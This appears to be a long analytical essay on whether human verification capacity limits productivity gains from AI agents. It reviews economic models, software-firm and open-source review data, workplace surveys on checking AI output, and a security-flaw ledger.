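Alignment is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely agents do what people intend. Suppose it is 0.9, and people verify 600 of every 1,000 units of agent work. The externality is then 0.1 times the 400 unverified units, or 40 units. If firms triple agent work to 3,000 units and still verify only 600, the externality rises to 240. Alignment may also decline, since under the model's assumptions it erodes when agents' abilities exceed people's capacity to correct them. If it fell to 0.8, the externality would be 480.

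Firms have a second reason to spend too little on verification. A firm that develops a better way to check agents pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, because other firms can learn from it. Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification will be undersupplied unless liability, insurance or public investment changes these incentives.

The mathematics does not fully support this conclusion. In Catalini and colleagues' equation for a firm's profit, revenue comes from output, and unverified agent work adds nothing to output. The firm would therefore have a good reason to verify even without liability, because checking would turn worthless work into something it could sell. The finding that spending on verification collapses without liability comes from a simpler equation that leaves out revenue. Catalini and colleagues present this part of the paper as a sketch and defer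 the full derivation to a later version.

The argument works better if customers pay for unverified output because they can't distinguish it from verified output. Catalini and colleagues describe such a market, in which cheap unaudited work drives out careful work. But unverified work then earns the firm money, at least until customers discover the problem. The externality is therefore most plausible where errors are discovered late and harm someone other than the firm. A firm has much more reason to check its work if customers notice errors within a day.

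### The assumptions behind the cap

The model's strongest assumption is that agent work adds nothing to output unless someone verifies it, even when alignment is perfect and the externality is zero. Under this assumption, an agent that was always right would contribute nothing on unchecked tasks.

If the $300 in the example above is the whole harm from an error, and the firm bears all of it, releasing the output unread is worth $80 and checking it first is worth $52, so the firm would be right not to check. The team that receives 100 changes a week and can review 60 has 40 left over. If an error costs $300, releasing those 40 unread is worth $3,200 a week. If an error costs $3,000, releasing them unread loses $2,200, and the team should hold them back. Verification capacity is a hard limit on useful output only where errors are so frequent or harmful that unread work has no value on average.

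Sampling weakens the assumption further, because checking some outputs provides information about the ones nobody has read. If a firm checks 60 outputs chosen at random from a large batch and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 in the batch are wrong. This is enough for product descriptions, where a 5% error rate may be tolerable, but not for payments, where a single error could be ruinous. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to rely on sampling as volumes grow, but their formula for output leaves out what a sample shows about the unchecked work.

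The model also assumes that verification depends on human time, which is partly true by definition. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test on a program, Catalini and colleagues count that check as part of doing the task. They use "verification" only for checks that machines can't yet perform, so the practical question is how much checking remains for people. The paper also assumes a large penalty when AI checks AI, because the two may share blind spots, but does not estimate it.

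Herbold instead assumes that agents can review code and search for security flaws without human supervision, so a simulated team can buy more checking without using more of its developers' time. The cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budgets on finding bugs. Each extra reviewing agent helped less than the one before, and bugs that reached customers were still the largest cost. People also cost more than agents in most scenarios. Under these assumptions, verification absorbs a large part of the gains from agents, but a team can relax the limit by spending more on agents as well as by adding human hours.

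More expertise may ease the limit on verification less than expected. Catalini and colleagues hold wages fixed in the core version of their model, so experience always makes verification cheaper. But if an expert who works twice as fast charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues consider this possibility and expect firms to reserve their best experts for fields such as healthcare and finance, where mistakes are expensive for the firm itself.

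People may still be needed even when machine checks are cheap and reliable, because someone has to answer for the result. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish the cost of verifying an output from whether a firm can transfer responsibility for it. They expect firms to use an outside service as an interchangeable component when verification is cheap and responsibility is transferable. If either condition fails, they expect the responsible organisation to keep control of the evidence, review and approval.

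An audit firm, for example, might use an outside agent to extract figures from thousands of documents, but the firm would still be responsible for the audit opinion it signs. Its capacity therefore depends partly on how many qualified people are able and willing to sign. The firm would miss this limit if it measured only the hours needed to find errors.

Hydari and Muzaffar also identify a kind of checking that a count of outputs leaves out. When employees write instructions for agents, they may include rules about which insurance claims to escalate or how to rank suppliers. These rules often have no owner, version history or record of testing. The firm must eventually find them, test them and reconcile them with its official policies. Hydari and Muzaffar call this accumulated burden "rule debt". Their paper is theoretical and does not measure the size of the burden.

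### How carefully a worker chooses to check

So far, the team has decided how long each review should take, but in practice the reviewer often decides how carefully to look. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes this choice rationally.

The worker can do a task or delegate it to an AI system. After delegating, the worker chooses how much effort to put into verification, on a scale from 0 to 1. More effort catches more of the AI's errors but places a greater burden on the worker. A worker who catches an error redoes the task but may still get it wrong. The worker benefits from success and loses from failure, but usually has less at stake than the employer.

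The net benefit of checking is the AI's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors the worker's effort catches and by the value to the worker of catching one, minus the burden of that effort. As the AI becomes more accurate, a check is less likely to find an error, so even a worker who is neither lazy nor too trusting of the AI has less reason to check.

In the paper's default settings, the worker gains 8 units from success, loses 6 from failure and succeeds 75% of the time when working alone. Two further numbers describe the worker's abilities. *Verification reliability* measures how well effort turns into caught errors, and *execution efficiency* measures how cheaply the worker can do the task alone. If these are 1 and 0.5, catching an error is worth 8 units to the worker. For an AI with accuracy *p*, the worker chooses the effort *s* that maximises:

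*8 × (1 − p) × (1 − 1/(1 + 2s)) − s*

The best choice is *s* = (4√(1 − *p*) − 1)/2, or zero if that is negative. The figures below come from applying Huang and colleagues' default functions to three levels of accuracy; their paper does not report them. The last column repeats the calculation with the employer's default gains, losses and share of the effort cost.

| AI accuracy | Effort the worker chooses | AI errors caught | Undetected errors per 100 tasks | Undetected errors per 300 tasks | Effort that would suit the employer best |
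|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 14.8 | 44.4 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 7.9 | 23.7 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 0.75 |

When accuracy rises from 65% to 90%, the AI makes 71% fewer errors per task, but undetected errors per task fall by only 47% because the worker checks less. If the firm also triples the volume of work from 100 tasks to 300, total undetected errors rise from about 15 to 24. They would have fallen to about 13 if the worker had kept checking effort at 0.68. At 95% accuracy the worker doesn't check at all, and 300 tasks produce about 15 undetected errors, as many as 100 tasks did at 65% accuracy.

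These counts leave out errors that the worker catches but fails to correct. There are about five of these per 100 tasks at 65% accuracy and almost none at the higher accuracy levels. With these errors included, total failures would fall from about 20 to 15 if a firm moved from 100 tasks at 65% accuracy to 300 tasks at 95%. Better AI can therefore outweigh both weaker checking and greater volume, but only if the improvement is large.

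The employer would prefer much more checking than it gets. Even when the AI is 90% accurate, the employer would want maximum effort, while the worker chooses 0.13. The firm's capacity to verify depends on reviewers' incentives as well as their hours, so reviewers with plenty of time could still check little. If a crowded queue doubled the cost of effort, a worker checking an AI with 65% accuracy would halve effort to 0.34, and undetected errors would rise from 15 to 21 per 100 tasks.

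A more accurate AI can lower the quality of the work. A worker might do the task quickly alone, with an execution efficiency of 0.8, but be poor at spotting the AI's errors, with a verification reliability of 0.1. Under the default settings, this worker does the task alone when the AI is right 65% of the time, and succeeds in 75% of cases. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the worker delegates, because saving effort matters more to them than the slightly higher chance of success from working alone. Checking the AI's output still isn't worthwhile, so the success rate falls to 70%. Huang and colleagues find the same pattern among other workers who are efficient on their own but weak at verification.

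The paper offers little evidence on how large these effects are in real workplaces. Huang and colleagues chose the default settings to make the effects visible, and in the basic model they assume that workers know how accurate the AI is. They also fit the model to data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise to show how to apply the model to data, not to test it.

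## Is human review the limit in software firms?

Software is a good place to test the theory because programmers' tools record who wrote each change, who looked at it and when it went into use. The usual unit is the pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the main code. In one firm that researchers followed for more than two years, the number of pull requests per developer doubled despite limited human review. The firm let a growing share of its code through with little or no human reading.

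### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company already encouraged AI use and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable setting, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

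Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. Developers started using AI in different months, so to estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed.

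Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, a rise of 30%. Meanwhile, colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. Dividing 1.3 by 1.1 gives an estimated 18% increase from AI. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design because people start at different times and the estimate compares two changes.

The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have followed the same trend. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption. But the keenest developers may also have changed other habits in the month they started using it.

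He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. The later gain is less certain because productive developers also increase their AI use faster. When the researchers estimated the effect as a single average step, with the same controls, the increase was 22%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI probably raised output at this firm, but the size of the increase remains unclear.

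Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The cost per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, as monthly spending on Claude Code, the firm's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

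### Where the extra pull requests went

The firm also had more developers by the end, and its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received *substantive review*, meaning a human review with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, roughly half received only a human approval without a comment. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

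These shares look different once growth in volume is included. The table below combines the two for every 100 pull requests the firm handled at the start, assuming both cover the same periods.

| Type of human review | At the start | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |
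| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |

Careful human review grew by about as much as the number of reviewers, and nearly all the extra pull requests were either silently approved or received no human review. Records for individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the rise, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

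If the firm had kept the share of pull requests with written comments at 39%, and its reviewers had still commented on only 65, it could have handled about 167 pull requests instead of 310. Because the number of developers grew by about half, output per developer would have risen by roughly 13% instead of doubling. On this calculation, human review would have been a tight limit if the firm had enforced its old standard.

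Three commented reviews a month is hardly a full workload, though. The reviewers could probably have done more if the firm had rewarded it, so the number may have stayed flat because of the firm's priorities as much as reviewers' capacity. In Huang and colleagues' model, a reviewer with plenty of time still checks little when the personal benefit is small. This firm had set a target for merged code, but He and colleagues describe no target for how carefully people read it.

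Waiting times show the same diversion of work. He and colleagues measured how long it took 90% of merged pull requests to go from first commit (the author's first saved change) to merging. That time peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received substantive review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before volume rose sharply. The firm had shortened the overall wait by sending fewer changes through substantive review, and late in the period it began letting AI review approve some changes automatically.

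Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so AI may not have caused the whole delay.

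### What the flat revert rate shows

If careful review had been catching serious errors, carefully reviewing a smaller share of the code might have led to problems such as more reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. Reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and across the company that share fell slightly. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same model.

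This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers often revert code within days if it breaks a product on release, so a large increase in such failures would probably have been visible. He and colleagues also checked whether developers who merged AI-authored code soon had to repair it. Within one or two weeks, those developers opened more pull requests of every kind in the same repository, but bug fixes did not increase noticeably more than new features.

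The revert rate is a poor measure of slower or less obvious harm. Developers have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. They also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than features or maintenance work, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Their check on follow-up repairs covers only those made by the same author in the same repository within two weeks, and it doesn't measure whether code is becoming harder to maintain. With about three times as much code merged, even an unchanged failure rate would mean roughly three times as many failures.

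Reverts may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the AI-written code was good enough to need less checking. Or human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. Review also spreads knowledge of the code and trains new staff, and the harm from losing these benefits would take longer to appear. The first two explanations would mean that the firm's capacity to verify had grown along with its output, even though its human reviewers couldn't keep up. The data can't show whether any of these explanations is right or whether faults are building up that nobody has found.

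### Gains for individual developers

A much larger study found a similar rise in individual output. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. Copilot is Microsoft's coding assistant, and all three researchers work at the company. They compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with their weeks without it, which removes lasting differences in skill, role and team. They also controlled for time spent in coding tools and web browsers, because engineers might both write more code and use Copilot more in a busy week.

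Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks with none. In weeks of moderate use the increase was 39%, so going from moderate to heavy use added very little. Heilman and colleagues found that using AI in Word or Teams did not predict more pull requests, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect weeks when engineers worked harder. The increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pull requests. An unusually easy task could still lead someone to use Copilot more and finish more in the same week.

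Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' work in weeks of heavy use. This is weak evidence that review kept up, because the study was not designed to detect a bottleneck. The analysis removes any effect common to all the engineers in a given week, which would include the effect of a company-wide backlog. It also leaves out pull requests still open after 28 days, which would include those stuck longest in a queue. Finally, it counts reviews without measuring their depth, and at the firm He and colleagues studied, the number of reviews per person rose while the number with comments did not.

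METR has run randomised trials on a narrower question, how long developers take to finish a task. The first, in early 2025, had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

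A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks for that reason, and these were likely to be the tasks on which AI helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates the speed-up at 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected a large time saving.

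METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Timing a program is most of what it takes to tell whether it runs faster, so the task needed little human judgment of the result.

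These trials suggest that developers using current tools are faster than the 2025 result implied. They don't measure how long the finished work waits for someone else to review it.

### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and review history, so researchers can see whether the pattern in He and colleagues' firm appears elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether developers understand the code they are responsible for. As background, the paper examines 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

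Human review held up better here. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. But this gap disappears when the researchers weight repositories by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few busy repositories may account for it.

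Human review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among repositories active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 44%. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group by volume alone, so some of the accounts may run ordinary automation and not AI agents. Even so, one would expect human review to decline first for accounts that produce a lot of work.

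In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, they left 1.8 where there was no detectable AI use and 1.4 where there was. Multiplying the monthly rates by the amount of reviewed code, excluding high-volume accounts, shows that total comments roughly doubled between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the amount of reviewed code more than quadrupled. As in the firm, people did more reviewing overall but less per line of code.

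Part of this thinning may be harmless. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, and AI tools may write wordier code. Comments also declined on pull requests with no sign of AI, perhaps because many developers use AI in ways that leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period and treat that as a minimum.

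In another set of public projects, human review of agents' work became more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged pull requests by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human authors. Developers apparently trusted agents at first and then became more careful.

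That finding depends on what counts as independent review. For about 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the work was the developer who had assigned it to the agent. Agents' work receives independent review more often than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such records alone can't show whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

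Agarwal and colleagues therefore turned to what programmers think. They analysed 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions, using a language model to help sort them, and built a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Some programmers call review the new bottleneck, while others say that AI can do it without people. The theory's central claim is that AI has no fixed effect on software quality, because the outcome depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. That fits the differences between the firm and these projects, but the theory rests on opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiasts and vendors are overrepresented among the writers.

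Some projects have increased output and discussion together. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. Merged pull requests, contributors and comments per pull request all rose substantially, and people rather than bots accounted for most of the increase. Some of the new contributors could presumably also review, but a firm has to pay for the same increase in people.

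Open-source maintainers can also leave a pull request unmerged indefinitely, whereas company staff have a reason to approve pull requests if their managers count how many are merged. This difference may be why human review held up better in public projects than in the firm He and colleagues studied.

### From merged code to finished software

Merged code isn't necessarily useful. One organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase, but could not work out what the extra lines were worth.

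The best evidence on finished work comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They used the same kind of staggered comparison as He and colleagues, but with firms rather than individual developers, comparing those that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%.

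Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed items in Jira, a program teams use to track tasks. A team closes an "issue" when the work on it is in use, and an "epic" when it completes a whole project or feature. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to rule out chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Firms might have been completing bigger issues instead of more of them, so the researchers also estimated how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

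Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These firms seem to have kept reviewing and been delayed as a result, whereas the firm He and colleagues studied avoided much of the delay by reviewing less. The two studies may also be compatible because He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data, so their firm could have doubled its pull requests without finishing many more projects.

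It is harder to show that review caused the shortfall. Review slowed while finished work failed to keep pace with code, but firms may also have lacked clear requirements or people to launch new features. Many firms had used agents only briefly by March 2026, and developers at the firm He and colleagues studied took about nine months to double their output. More experience could still produce gains after the period Chen and Stratton's data cover.

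Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that gains in coding shrank on the way to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. If the two start out equally important in the standard formula, doubling AI's contribution while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI would raise it by only 26%.

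The human effort in this estimate includes more than review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code make up roughly 25% to 35% of software development work. At 30%, doubling the speed of that work would cut total effort by only 15%. Review is only part of the remaining 70%, which also includes meetings, documentation, debugging and working out what to build, so faster review alone would not remove the limit. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps in four major app marketplaces but no increase in total use, so weak demand may be another limit.

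Companies that sell software tools often describe review as the main constraint. Google Cloud, for example, published an engineer's account that said the bottleneck had moved to the people who review, test and integrate agents' output, but the account gives no data. Vendors of engineering analytics, such as Faros AI, can measure review times across many customers. Their figures deserve less weight than the studies above if they compare heavy and light users of AI without accounting for other differences between them. These vendors also benefit when customers believe they have a bottleneck to measure. Chen and Stratton's data also came from a vendor, Jellyfish, but the researchers compared firms before and after adoption, and Jellyfish checked the paper only for confidential information.

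AI laboratories may be furthest along in working around human review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't review code as fast as its models generate it. They also cite the creator of Claude Code, who says the company has reached a stage where automatic reviews act as a safeguard and people step in only by exception. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to work whose quality only an experienced person can judge.

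## In other work, is the limit verification or the models themselves?

Outside software, few firms keep records of who checked an agent's work and what happened to it afterwards, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. These suggest that many firms still use AI too little for verification to limit their gains. Heavy users spend much of the time AI saves them on making its output usable, but checking is only part of that work, and better models or data would remove some of the rest.

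### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had changed each firm's productivity, meaning sales per employee, over the past three years. Executives chose from five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%, and 89% chose no impact. The researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

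About 31% of the firms used no AI, so they had no effect to report. If every firm that noticed an effect used AI, about one in six users noticed one. "Use" also covered many technologies, including robots and image processing, and only 41% of firms generated text with a language model. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Few of these firms can have had much agent work to verify.

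Sales per employee can also miss improvements. A firm whose accountants close the books two days sooner shows no gain unless it then sells more or employs fewer people. Executives may also overlook an effect of half a per cent and choose "no impact". These questions measured only the size of the effect, not its cause.

In the same winter, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed about 750 American finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. The executives' direct estimates of how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025 averaged 1.8%. They also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment, and the researchers subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. This implied gain averaged 0.6%, the same as for a firm where AI raised revenue by 0.5% and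 cut staff by 0.1%.

Two-thirds of the gain that executives perceived was therefore missing from revenue and staffing. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. In support, they point out that executives expected the implied gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, the level the executives had perceived a year earlier. But verification could also explain the gap, since an executive who sees drafts arrive faster may overlook the hours that colleagues spend correcting them. Weak demand could explain it too, if the firm had nobody to sell the extra output to.

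More than 40% of the firms had not invested in AI in 2025. Of these, 42% considered the technology too immature, 36% said their staff lacked training, 36% had privacy concerns and 33% were uncertain what AI could do. None of the ten reasons Baslandze and colleagues list concerns checking AI's work. This is at most weak evidence against a verification limit, because an executive worried about unreliable output might well have chosen "immature", and a firm that hasn't adopted AI has no output to check. But the median firm in the sample spent only about $2,000 on AI that year, so it is unlikely to have run out of reviewers.

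### The burden of checking

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes the problem for individual workers in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Citing a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems, Feigh uses *verification burden* to mean the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. People writing a report usually know when it is finished, but people checking one have trouble knowing when to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error or what the error would look like. Finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking.

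Feigh doesn't think that existing studies establish a universal verification "tax". Some press coverage of the article was less careful, including *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), whose headline claimed that errors were erasing any productivity gains. Feigh cites METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down. METR randomised access to AI but not the amount of checking, so the trial can't show how much of the delay came from verification.

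A large burden of checking also doesn't prove that verification is the limit. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) distinguishes this burden, the labour of checking, from a bottleneck, which exists when the capacity to check limits an organisation's productivity. Suppose AI saves an analyst five hours a week and checking its work takes two. Checking uses up 40% of the saving, but the analyst still gains three hours, and the firm's output may depend on something else, such as how many clients it has.

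Surveys disagree widely about the size of the burden. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on computers. They reported that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the report calls "botsitting". Workday's *Beyond Productivity* draws on 3,200 people at firms with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* summarises a survey of 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives in Britain and the United States.

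| Survey | Time saved per week | Time lost per week | Share of saving lost | What counts as lost time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and colleagues | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | 58% | Supplying information, checking and fixing |
| Workday | 1 to 7 hours for most employees | Not reported as an average | 37% | Fixing poor AI output received from others |
| Slashdot, executives | 4 hours 36 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes | 94% | Reviewing AI output |
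| Slashdot, desk workers | 3 hours 36 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes | 106% | Reviewing AI output |

The surveys count different things as lost time, which explains some of the disagreement. They also rely on people's estimates of their own hours. A worker who says AI saves four hours may already have subtracted the time spent checking its work. Subtracting it again would count that time twice and could make a real gain look like a loss.

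AI may save little time to begin with. Fortune (2025) reports on a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who matched survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to records of their hours and pay. Users of AI saved an average of 3% of their time, or about 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. The study covered earlier tools, and the workers that Hinds and colleagues surveyed were more enthusiastic about AI than most. Even so, if the Danish workers' estimates didn't already subtract time spent checking AI's work, they had little saved time to lose to checking.

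Some of the sponsors have products to sell. Glean, which sells an AI tool for searching a firm's internal information, funds the institute behind *The Work AI Index*, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. Workday sells software for managing staff, and its report recommends investing more in employees. Still, there is wide agreement that checking AI work has become a common task. People Matters, a human-resources publication, reports that 52% of the 11,749 employees in a Boston Consulting Group survey were spending more time reviewing and correcting AI output.

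Hinds and colleagues divide the 6.4 hours by activity. Workers spent 2.3 hours giving AI tools information they lacked, 2.2 hours supervising output, 1.7 hours debugging and 0.2 hours on other tasks such as cleaning up after colleagues. Only the supervision is mainly verification. Better models should reduce the debugging, and giving the tools better access to the firm's information should reduce the time workers spend supplying it. Automating all the supervision would save these workers about 13% of the time they spend on AI.

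Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who gained least. Supervision may produce the gains, or people who are good with AI may give it harder work that needs more attention. Either way, spending a lot of time on supervision is not a sign that AI is failing to help.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

When a worker skips the checks, a colleague may have to do them instead. "Workslop" is a common name for AI-generated work that looks professional but isn't good enough to use. Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review* describes a survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% of whom had received workslop in the past month. They spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance, and the researchers valued that time at $186 a month per person. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that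 is almost 4% of pay.

These figures depend on the recipients' judgment that AI was to blame. People also sent each other poor reports before AI, and the figures don't show how much time those reports wasted. The extra cost of workslop is therefore probably less than $186, although bad work could take longer to recognise when it looks polished.

*AI Debt*, a paper on the hidden costs of AI at work, argues that the person who creates unchecked output often isn't the one who bears the burden. Workday's 37% figure reflects this, because it compares the time people save on their own work with the time they spend fixing what others send them. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports the same complaint from Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify. The article also cites freelance marketplace data showing more demand for people to clean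 up AI work.

Workslop is evidence of too little verification, but not necessarily of too little capacity to verify. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Many could presumably have found the time. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 12% of workers admitted to delivering AI output that they believed was wrong. More capacity to check would have made no difference there because those workers already suspected the error, but holding them accountable for what they send might have helped.

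### Software flaws awaiting repair

In computer security, the evidence comes from counts rather than people's recollections. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

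AI is finding flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them, but the delay could arise at several points. A maintainer has to confirm that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, write a repair, test that the repair doesn't break anything else and release it. Confirming the flaw and testing the repair are verification. The other steps are what Naito calls response and a firm would call integration. The totals don't show how many of the 4,866 flaws are waiting at each step, and some flaws may have been reported only recently or repaired without anyone recording it.

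An AI model that supplied a repair with every report would help if writing repairs were the slow step. But if testing them were the slow step, maintainers would have 4,866 repairs to test and wouldn't fix much more. So the ledger is good evidence of a limit outside the model, but it doesn't establish that the limit is verification.

### What the models can do

Better checking helps only if agents produce good work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra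 each reached about 21%.

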